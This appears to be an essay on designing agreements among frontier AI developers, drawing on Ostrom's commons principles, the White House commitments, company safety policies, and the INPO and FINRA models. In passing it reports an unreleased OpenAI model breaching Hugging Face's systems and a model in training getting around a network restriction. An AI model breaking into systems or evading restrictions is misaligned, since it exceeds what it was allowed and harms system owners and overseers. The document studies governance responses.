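The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed themselves, in some cases for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared them with similar systems that had failed and drew up eight design principles, three of which are directly relevant to AI agreements. The long-lived systems had clear boundaries, so everyone knew who could use the resource and what it included. Its monitors were users or answered to them. Sanctions were graduated, with light penalties for a first offence and heavier ones for repeated or serious offences.

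In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows to the mountain pasture than they could feed over the winter. Anyone could count the cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine.

AI developers are in a harder position than Törbel's farmers, who could see how many cows their neighbours grazed. A developer can't count a rival's training runs so easily. A single launch could also do irreversible damage, whereas an extra cow only eats some of the neighbours' grass. And because a lead in AI may last only a few weeks, developers have less reason to protect their standing with each other than farmers who expected their grandchildren to use the same pasture.

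Ostrom's criteria for choosing cases to study would have excluded AI developers. She left out cases where users could do major harm to outsiders, and cases where a group could form a cartel large enough to affect prices. If one developer's model broke into hospitals, most of the victims would be outside the agreement, and four leading developers that coordinate their launches might well affect the market. So although her principles are a good checklist for an AI agreement, they are weak evidence that one would work.

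### Scope, admission and duty

A scope clause determines which models and activities the rules cover. Without one, a developer can agree that a failed test should stop a launch but deny that the rules cover its own launch. Developers have argued this way before. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. A month earlier, Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public but called the release experimental, and it published a report on the model only weeks later.

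A small change in wording can determine whether a rule applies to a member at all. When eight more companies joined the 2023 White House commitments, the White House changed the scope from models more powerful than any on the market to models more powerful than each company's own best, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Under the original wording, a company well behind the leaders might have signed without ever having a model that the commitments covered.

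Many rules cover only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, which is simple but leaves gaps. *Beyond Training* describes four ways to stay below such a threshold, including letting a smaller model do more computing each time someone uses it. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that does more computing during use. If the agreement covered only models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, A's model, built the second way, could fail the cyber test and still be outside it. A better rule would make training compute one of several grounds for testing a model and let the test results trigger the duties.

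The rules should also cover models before launch. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face's systems had not been released, so a rule about launches would not have applied to it.

An admission clause sets Ostrom's other boundary, which defines who can be a member. If any company could join, A would hesitate to describe its model's new method of attack, because a member with poor security might leak it. Open admission would also invite adverse selection. Checking D only on entry isn't enough, because D can cut its testing team the following year. The rules could require members to requalify every year, though a demanding annual check would somewhat reduce the regime's coverage.

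The duty clause needs a trigger, an action and a deadline. In its charter, OpenAI promises to assist a safety-conscious rival that comes close to artificial general intelligence, but the promise lacks a clear trigger. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the charter defines neither "safety-conscious" nor "close". The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, without committing OpenAI to using it. OpenAI could therefore keep competing indefinitely without clearly breaking the promise.

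Members would have trouble misunderstanding a specific rule like this one, even if they disliked it: "If a model breaks into the standard practice network unaided, its developer must inform the other members within 48 hours and must not release the model until an outside tester confirms that the safeguards hold."

Ostrom also found that lasting rules fit local conditions. In the White House commitments, companies that mostly don't develop models made the same promise to protect model weights as companies that do. A uniform text is easier to negotiate, but it gives some signers duties that have little relevance to them.

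### Evidence, access and decisions

If only A runs the cyber test, A can also decide not to run it. Severe consequences for failing make this worse, because they give A a reason to test less or to interpret an unclear result generously. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes this problem in Anthropic's old safety policy. Crossing a capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that its models had crossed one.

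An evidence clause should therefore require tests at fixed points and specify the test conditions, such as whether the model's safeguards are switched off. It should also give outsiders access before release, including to the logs, because A could otherwise show them only its successful runs. The company's staff can also provide evidence. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. The company must also show at least 200 employees the full text of its Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models, so it would have difficulty hiding a failed test.

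The fishers Ostrom studied watched one another's boats. The equivalent here would be for developer B's engineers to inspect developer A's model. They are probably among the people best able to judge it, but A has obvious reasons to keep them away from unreleased work. Outside testers avoid this problem, but they may feel pressure to be lenient if they want A's business next year. Paying them from a common fund and having someone other than A choose who tests A would reduce that pressure.

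Someone must also decide what the test results mean. Anthropic (2026) found this difficult for biological risks. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were low-risk, but the results didn't show that they were high-risk either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards while it remained unsure. An agreement should say in advance whether an unclear result stops a launch, so that a developer doesn't decide this for itself just before it wants to launch.

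Voting by the members is a poor way to decide whether a model has passed. If a failure held back only A, then B, C and D would gain customers by voting that A had failed. If a failure held back all four, each would have a commercial reason to vote that A had passed. Ostrom's principles give the people affected by rules a say in changing them, and developers could reasonably vote on general standards, but someone who gains nothing either way should rule on individual models.

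### Penalties and appeals

Suppose launching on time is worth $200 million more to A than launching six weeks late, and the other members have an even chance of discovering that A ignored the test. A would then be better off, on average, ignoring the test if the penalty were below $400 million. A private reprimand would not be enough. The members could make A forfeit a large deposit, publicize the violation or revoke a valuable certificate. But if they stopped sending A their warnings about flaws, they would make A's next model more dangerous.

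The systems Ostrom studied worked with light first penalties. She argued that most users will follow the rules as long as they see others doing so, and that a small fine shows someone is watching without driving out a person who broke a rule once. This would suit many breaches of an AI agreement. If a company reports a failure three days late, a warning will do, and a second late report might lead to a public notice. But a regime can't treat a dangerous launch leniently just because it is the company's first. The penalty should depend mainly on the harm the breach could cause, rather than on the number of earlier breaches.

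Testers might also make mistakes, such as accidentally leaving a password where A's model could find it, so that the break-in proves very little. If the agreement has no appeals clause, A must either accept the mistake or leave. The long-lived systems Ostrom studied had quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. In Valencia, for example, farmers who share irrigation canals take their disputes to a water court that meets every Thursday.

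A's launch should wait while its appeal is pending, because otherwise A would appeal against every failure. Independent experts should rule within days, since a two-month appeal would penalize A by two months even if A won. If the rules make B hold back a model because A's model failed, B needs a right of appeal as well.

### Exit and amendment

Without a notice period, A could resign on the morning of its launch. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests four months' notice for a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model. He pictures a country outside the treaty that has enough chips to reach the cap and is starting to build the facilities. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so a member that gave notice when the building work began could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short for a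 treaty. About 72% of the notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements were longer.

The calculation is different for companies, because A already has its data centres and could be ready to race within days. Four months would still be enough for A, because its duties would continue for more than three months after the planned launch. A longer period would bind members more firmly but might deter them from joining. The agreement should also keep some duties in force after a member leaves, such as keeping the others' secrets.

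Members may have good reasons to leave, such as being overtaken by an outsider. Some treaties let a state withdraw if it explains which extraordinary events led it to do so. This can lead to disputes about whether the explanation is good enough. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

Finke also distinguishes one member's departure from relaxing the limits for everybody. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the time before it preparing to speed up. Letting a council of experts decide when it is safe to continue may be more accurate, but members may not share the council's view of the risks. Finke recommends combining the two, with a fixed period after which a new organisation, founded at the start, would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. He wrote about states,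 but companies that limited their own training would face the same choice.

An amendment clause matters because members could otherwise change a duty just as it became burdensome. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In May 2025, when the company was about to introduce stricter security for the first time, it revised the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only insiders working for a state. Anthropic said the dangers the standard addressed did not justify the extra protection. That may well be right, but a company that can rewrite a standard in the month it has to meet it is open to suspicion.

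Anthropic publishes each new version of its safety policy with a list of changes, which its board must approve. A shared regime could add a delay so that no amendment applied to a model already in testing. It would also need a voting rule. If all four members had to agree, any one developer could block stricter rules, but under a simple majority, three rivals could adopt a standard that mainly hurt the fourth. Requiring agreement from three of the four developers and an independent panel might avoid both problems.

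### The failed test under three arrangements

Suppose now that A has joined the Frontier Model Forum. It could warn the other members about the result, but it is unclear how quickly it would have to, since, as Felstead notes, very few details of how the sharing works are public. Only A's own review process, applying A's own rule, might stop the launch.

Under the White House Accord, A's safety team, its outside auditor and a committee of its board should learn of the failure through A's four layers of control. A director who reads that the company ignored a failed cyber test may worry about personal liability, so these layers could have some effect. But the Accord doesn't require A to warn B or to postpone the launch.

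Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a much stricter system in 2023, which they called coordinated pausing. In Felstead's account it has five steps:

- Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
- If a model fails, its developer stops training it further, stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
- The other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
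- Researchers investigate the capability and put safety precautions in place.
- Work resumes only when the models reach certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to put coordinated pausing into practice. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, sign separate contracts with the same "mutual auditor", or pause because a law required it. Under the auditor contracts, each developer would promise to pause if its own model failed or if the auditor announced that another developer's model had.

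| After A's model fails | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord | Mutual auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it? | Other members, if A tells them | A's safety team, auditor and board committee | The auditor and the other developers under contract |
| Must A postpone the launch? | Only if its own rules say so | Only if its own rules say so | Yes |
| Must B hold back a similar model? | No | No | Yes |
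| When may A launch? | When A decides | When A decides | When the model meets the safety thresholds |
| What if A launches anyway? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | A breaks its contract with the auditor |

The mutual auditor would change A's decision the most, mainly because A would no longer fear that B will launch while A makes repairs. B would also want A's problem solved quickly and might lend engineers to help.

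The design also has weaknesses. A promises the auditor that it will pause, so B may have no right to sue if A launches anyway. The auditor could sue, but a court might award it little because it would have lost little money. The contract would need to state a sum that A must pay, or name the other developers as beneficiaries. The word "similar" could also cause trouble. If B's model has passed the same test, B will object to stopping work on it. A developer that trails far behind may have no similar model, so it could keep working while the leaders waited. The auditor would also be under strong pressure to pass A's model, because failing it could halt most of the industry.

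Felstead thinks even separate contracts with an auditor might breach US antitrust law (discussed in a later section). A legally required pause would not breach it.

### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

The 2023 White House commitments had duties but almost none of the other clauses, so they are a rough test of how companies treat such promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models internally. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The team counted only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024.

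The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple did worst, with four. The two researchers initially disagreed on nearly a quarter of the 480 judgements, partly because the commitments were vague and the companies' documents varied so much in detail. If two people who have studied a promise closely often can't agree on whether a company kept it, the company has little to fear from critics who say it didn't.

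Companies best kept the commitment to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, with an average score of 92%. That average is inflated because eight of the 16 companies made no models that produced either, and they mostly got full marks anyway. The other eight averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

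Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The study gives the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because it lists Palantir as having both zero and full marks. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

The study measures what companies disclose rather than how safe they are, so a zero here doesn't mean that a company's weights were easy to steal. A company may sensibly keep its security arrangements secret, and it could raise its score by publishing a description of what it already did.

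The Frontier Model Forum's six members averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because Forum membership earned companies a point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. All six members also got the point for sharing information with other companies. Without these two indicators, the members would average about 73% and the others about 42%, so most of the gap would remain.

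The study can't show how much the Forum improved its members' conduct because it has no scores from before they joined. The four founders set up the Forum in the same month they made their promises. Amazon and Meta joined ten months later and tied for the lowest score among the members, at 66.7% each. We would expect this pattern if membership gradually improves conduct, but also if the most careful companies joined first.

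Early signing doesn't help separate the explanations either. Inflection, the only first-round signer outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, no better than most later signers, which suggests that signing early did little by itself. But this is one company, and most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024.

Money can't fully explain the gap, since Apple and Nvidia are among the richest companies in the world and scored 13% and 50%. The members all train frontier models, which the promises were mostly about, and employ people to write safety reports about them. The Forum's entry criteria also favour companies that publish the kind of material the study counted. Selection therefore probably accounts for most of the gap, though the Forum's technical guidance may have contributed.

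### Compliance since 2024

Companies have largely kept the promise they made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, though some were late. xAI published a draft in February 2025, missed its own three-month deadline for the final version, and released it in August. By early 2026 Anthropic and 11 other companies had such a framework, according to Williams and Freund.

Publishing a framework is now also partly a legal requirement. In May 2026 OpenAI released a separate document on how its practices meet California's rules and the EU code, and left the practices that go beyond the law in its older Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI can change those extra practices whenever it likes. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, after its model breached Hugging Face and the company found that Astra might have reached the Critical level.

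A harder test is whether companies follow their frameworks when doing so is against their interests. Some evidence from OpenAI is encouraging. It paused for 11 days in September 2026 after a model in training got around a network restriction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

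These decisions probably cost OpenAI a lot of money. But it made them soon after the Hugging Face attack, when any new accident would have been especially damaging, and outsiders must rely mostly on the company's own account of why it acted. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Its safety advisory group "may" review the decisions, so the company keeps some discretion.

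### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some companies' safety rules take competitors' conduct into account. Since an April 2025 revision, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company lower its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at "a level more protective".

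OpenAI presents the clause as a response to shifts among leading developers. A reasonable argument for it is that if anyone can buy a dangerous capability from D, A protects the public less by withholding the same capability, and still loses the customers. The clause might also discourage D a little from lowering its safeguards, since D would gain less by doing so if it expected A to follow.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the new framework appeared. One concern is that small adjustments by several companies could add up. In the earlier example of five developers, four members with a 2% chance of disaster and one outsider with a 10% chance produced a total risk of 17.0%. If one member relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 5%, the total rises to 19.5%. That member might argue that an increase of 2.5 percentage points is not meaningful. But if the other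 three do the same, the total reaches 26.7%. OpenAI's condition would work better if it required the company to count the adjustments that its rivals were likely to make in response.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. The original 2023 version committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. A footnote in the second version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. In February 2026 the company dropped the pause commitment.

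Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they had not persuaded others to act. The US government had shifted its focus from safety rules to competitiveness. And a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place, particularly protection against the most capable state hackers. The policy adds that if careful developers paused while careless ones went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

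The current policy contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay until it does.
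- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these requires a delay when the race is close and one rival is careless, which is the situation that most worries people who want common rules. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Its bar for an extremely capable model is also very high, since the model must, roughly, be able to replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model that broke into a practice network might be far below that bar, so A's failed test would not by itself trigger either promise to delay. Williams and Freund note that the February version also removed its references to cyber operations.

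In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable. Williams and Freund worry that the company has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also criticised Anthropic for doing too little to seek the regulation that its own argument called for. That criticism is somewhat weaker now that Amodei has called for a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models.

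Anthropic's old and new policies both let it do less when its rivals do less, but they have different defaults. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weak ones, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two approaches could lead to the same result. But Anthropic expects that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in, and it will then usually keep the default.

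A shared regime could supply the missing information. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds, and developers would have to prove that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. If an auditor checked that proof for every frontier developer and they all passed, Anthropic would have the strong evidence that its promise to match its competitors requires, and the promise would take effect without a new agreement. But if one competitor with an equally capable model refused the audit, Anthropic could say that it still lacked the evidence.

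## What made self-regulation hold in nuclear power and securities broking?

Anthropic could more easily apply its promise to match competitors' safeguards if no competitor could refuse an audit. Two American industries have come close to making audits impossible to refuse. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the country. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), on which Hassabis modelled his plan for an AI standards body, polices firms that trade securities for the public. Both are private bodies funded by their industries. INPO works mainly by embarrassing chief executives in front of one another, while FINRA can fine a firm or end its business.

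### Why every nuclear utility joined INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and before the end of the year the utilities that ran US nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of the institute, describes the utilities' position. The public would not distinguish carefully between one company's reactors and another's, so a second accident anywhere could have ruined companies that had done nothing wrong. One company's accident later affected other companies in Japan, where nearly all reactors stood idle for several years after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

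But a shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide one another's faults. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement and got one, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. The settlement protected the industry's reputation but did not make any reactor safer.

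Sharing the cost of accidents had not been enough to bring the utilities together. From 1975, US law required each operator to contribute if an accident at another company's plant caused very large losses, but nobody had to pay until that happened, and the utilities founded INPO only after there had been an accident.

The law doesn't require a utility to join INPO, but only members can get insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of long shutdowns. This insurance is valuable because a ruined reactor can cost its owner billions of dollars. INPO's inspections also affect the premiums. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined. Around 2011, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

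### Inspections and the chief executives' meetings

INPO's inspectors, some of them on loan from other utilities, check the equipment and watch how people work. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, by the nuclear safety campaign group TMI-Alert, reports that in December 1985 the inspectors found 431 shortcomings at the Pennsylvania plant, 141 of them in staff performance. They presented their findings to the company's chief executive in person and gave the plant an overall rating on a scale where 5 was the worst.

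The chief executives also meet several times a year. They must attend the meeting about the inspections, and those whose plants have done badly have to answer for it, according to Claims Journal (2010). Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units but knew less about two of its coal-fired ones.

### Peach Bottom

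Philadelphia Electric, which ran Peach Bottom, ignored INPO for years. Much of this history comes from a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's board in January 1988. The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors told the company's chief executive, James Everett, that the plant was getting worse. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low", then wrote again because the company's managers had been defensive about the results. In April 1986 he met Everett privately about a mistake with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar mistakes had happened at other plants, but Philadelphia Electric had not trained its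 operators to learn from them.

The government regulator, the NRC, also imposed a $200,000 penalty in June 1986 for operators' errors and criticised their "generally complacent attitude". Its chairman met Everett privately that November. INPO inspected the plant again in the autumn and raised its rating slightly, to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. It learned this from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired in late 1986 to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to the company's managers, without success. INPO had been warning the company for more than two years, but the plant kept running until the NRC's order.

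INPO had more influence once the reactors were idle. At Everett's request, it set up a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The company's plan dealt mainly with the plant and its operators, and in August Pate told a board committee that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation. After Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, the company let an INPO manager read the records at its headquarters. Witnesses described paper-ball fights, video games and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

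In a letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He wrote that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs but had apparently held nobody at head office responsible. He openly asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Austin forwarded the letter himself, adding that senior management accepted full responsibility. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* incorrectly describes INPO as having leaked damaging information to the NRC to get the company's leaders fired.

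Austin resigned five days later, and Everett retired in April. TMI-Alert links both departures to INPO's criticism. The new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, soon told the regulator that the shutdown order had been necessary, according to the NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988).

The shutdown cost the company far more than any fine. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) recorded that the company had to spend about $5 million a month on replacement electricity, and that state officials objected to its passing the extra cost on to customers. By August 1988 the company had lost more than $90 million, compared with the $1.25 million fine that the NRC proposed that month. The most damaging penalty was losing permission to run the plant, which INPO had no power to withdraw.

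NEIL's part is less clear. It had required the company to let it see INPO's reports since late 1984, so it should have known about the poor ratings. Pate mentions no action by NEIL before the shutdown in his long chronology. NEIL may have raised the premium, but if so, that didn't change the company's behaviour.

### The safety record and INPO's secrecy

US reactors became more reliable. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. US reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. A plant with frequent breakdowns and operator errors can't run near full power all year, so output is an indirect measure of safety.

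It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and stationed inspectors at every plant. Utilities also earned more when their reactors ran without interruption, so they had a commercial reason to improve maintenance. Because every utility joined INPO, we have no outsiders to compare with its members.

Rees considered the institute a surprising success, but in later work with Neil Gunningham he argued that the threat of stricter government regulation helped keep it effective. The Project on Government Oversight cast doubt on that threat in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), which accused the NRC of letting reactors run for years with known safety flaws and reported that many observers thought the industry had captured the agency. INPO and the NRC also both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, after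 years of inspections by both bodies, workers there found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

Outsiders could not easily judge INPO's work because it kept its ratings and reports confidential. In September 1988 Pennsylvania's governor, Robert Casey, ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release their files on Peach Bottom, after months of trying to persuade the company to share them. The company appealed. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from Critical Mass, a campaign group that had sued to see them.

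INPO defends confidentiality by arguing that people speak more frankly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear. That is plausible, but confidentiality also kept people living near Peach Bottom from learning what Everett knew in January 1986, that the plant had received the worst rating. Pate's criticism had its greatest effect after it reached people outside the company.

### How FINRA gets and disciplines its members

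FINRA relies on compulsory membership rather than on firms' concern for one another's reputations. In 1938 Congress let securities dealers form associations to regulate themselves, and the National Association of Securities Dealers opened the following year. Joining was voluntary, but the association could bar its members from giving outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so staying out was expensive. Some firms stayed out anyway, and from the 1960s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's securities regulator, had to supervise them directly. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that deals with the public. In 2007 the association became part of FINRA, which now has about 3,300 member firms.

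FINRA writes detailed rules, but it must submit them to the SEC, which can reject them or impose changes. FINRA's own staff examine the firms and monitor trading. In 2016 FINRA imposed about $174 million in fines and expelled 24 firms. In 2018 it imposed $61 million and expelled 16. Its largest fine was $57 million, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021. Robinhood also had to pay customers about $13 million. FINRA expels fewer than 1% of firms a year, but an expelled firm can no longer lawfully do most kinds of securities business.

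These powers have failed to stop some very large frauds. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member throughout his fraud, and he had served on the association's board. FINRA's own 2009 review found that at least five sources had warned the association between 2003 and 2005 about certificates of deposit sold by the financier Allen Stanford. Staff were unsure whether they had authority over certificates from an offshore bank, and Stanford's scheme continued until 2009. Compulsory membership is therefore of limited use if the rules don't clearly cover the dangerous activity.

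Smaller offences are also common. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Around half of advisers lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. There might be more misconduct without FINRA, but a good deal persists even though FINRA has legal powers.

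### The Alpine ruling

Expulsion, FINRA's strongest penalty, has recently become slower to use. In 2022 FINRA sanctioned the brokerage Alpine Securities for breaking its rules and ordered it to stop. FINRA later accused Alpine of disobeying the order and began an expedited proceeding to expel it. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was either a private body using government power without enough supervision or a part of the government that chose its officials unconstitutionally.

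A district court refused to halt FINRA's proceeding against Alpine Securities, partly because the SEC can review all of FINRA's decisions, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities*. A federal appeals court partly reversed the district court's ruling in November 2024. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* (2024) explains that FINRA may not expel Alpine through this proceeding until the SEC has fully reviewed the expulsion decision or the time to request a review has run out.

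The court thought Alpine was likely to win under the private nondelegation doctrine, which generally requires the government to supervise a private body with a legal regulatory role. Immediate expulsion differs from other sanctions because it forces the firm to close its securities business, which a successful review cannot undo, as the Yale Journal on Regulation notes. The three judges agreed about expulsion but divided 2–1 over FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). They left the question about FINRA's officials open.

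FINRA can still expel firms, but a dangerous one may stay in business while the SEC considers its case. If Congress made membership of an AI body a condition of selling frontier models, the body would probably face the same delay before it could expel a developer. A temporary hold on a single model might be easier to defend, because the developer would still be in business if it won its case. A voluntary body could expel members more freely, but members could keep selling models after leaving.

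### How similar is AI?

| | Nuclear power | Securities broking | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 26 utilities around 2011 | About 3,300 | Perhaps ten, depending on the definition |
| Why firms join | Shared reputation, insurance | The law requires it | Reputation, political pressure, shared information |
| Who checks | INPO teams, with staff from other utilities | FINRA's staff | Mostly the companies and auditors they hire |
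| Direct rivalry | Low when INPO began | High | High |
| Government regulator | The NRC can close a plant | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | The EU's AI Office can fine; no US agency has comparable powers |

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power most in its small number of firms. The heads of the leading developers could all meet in one room, and each would care what the others thought. A body that deals with a few large companies also doesn't need a bureaucracy like FINRA's.

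The developers' reputations are at least partly linked. Australia proposed its rules for every frontier developer partly because of an intrusion by one OpenAI agent. But AI companies can also gain from a rival's accident, since customers who leave OpenAI may go to Anthropic. Most nuclear utilities could not gain this way because they held regional monopolies.

That lack of rivalry made it easier for utilities to be frank with each other. A utility could lend an engineer to inspect another's reactor without risking much of its own business, but an AI developer that let a rival inspect its systems would be showing it unreleased work. The difference narrowed from the late 1990s, when many nuclear plants began selling into competitive electricity markets. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no sign that safety worsened at plants that changed owners in this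 process. But those plants had been members of INPO for years before they had to compete, whereas AI developers would have to build trust while already competing.

The oil industry's attempt to copy INPO may be a closer parallel. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a presidential commission saw several similarities with nuclear power. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that both industries depended on government permission to operate, and both knew more about their work than any regulator could. The commission's staff wanted a safety body that could reward and penalise companies and was not run by a lobby group such as the American Petroleum Institute, according to Insurance Journal's *White House Panel* (2010). Some commissioners suggested making membership compulsory for drilling in risky areas. But in 2011 the institute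 set up the industry's new safety centre itself. So a disaster and a shared reputation don't necessarily lead companies to create a body as strong as INPO.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear reactors do. Peach Bottom's two reactors started up in 1974 and are still running, so an inspection every two years can track their condition fairly well. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in two years, so inspectors would need to be present almost continuously, as Amodei's embedded evaluators would be.

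*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, many of them about weapons and treaties. Critics object that AI has countless uses and is harder to detect than nuclear material. Hatz replies that a comparison can help even where the two fields differ, for example by showing that a policy that worked for nuclear power would fail for AI. INPO's confidential ratings may be one such policy. They worked partly because the NRC had its own inspectors at the plants, and no US agency has similar access to AI developers.

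### Could compulsory insurance create an INPO for AI?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory insurance, which could create such a body before AI has an accident like Three Mile Island. Frontier developers would have to insure against specific catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure and attacks with chemical or biological weapons. Each developer would need cover of roughly $2 billion or more from an insurer with a strong financial rating. A developer could not use a subsidiary that insured only its parent, because the subsidiary would do little to restrain the parent.

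Trout, who proposes this, doubts that ordinary insurers would sell so much cover. From talking to insurers, he thinks a few might cover up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6–10% of that amount, but probably none would cover far more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurance companies form a joint pool if the developers didn't. Trout expects a mutual to be cheaper because it would return any surplus to its members.

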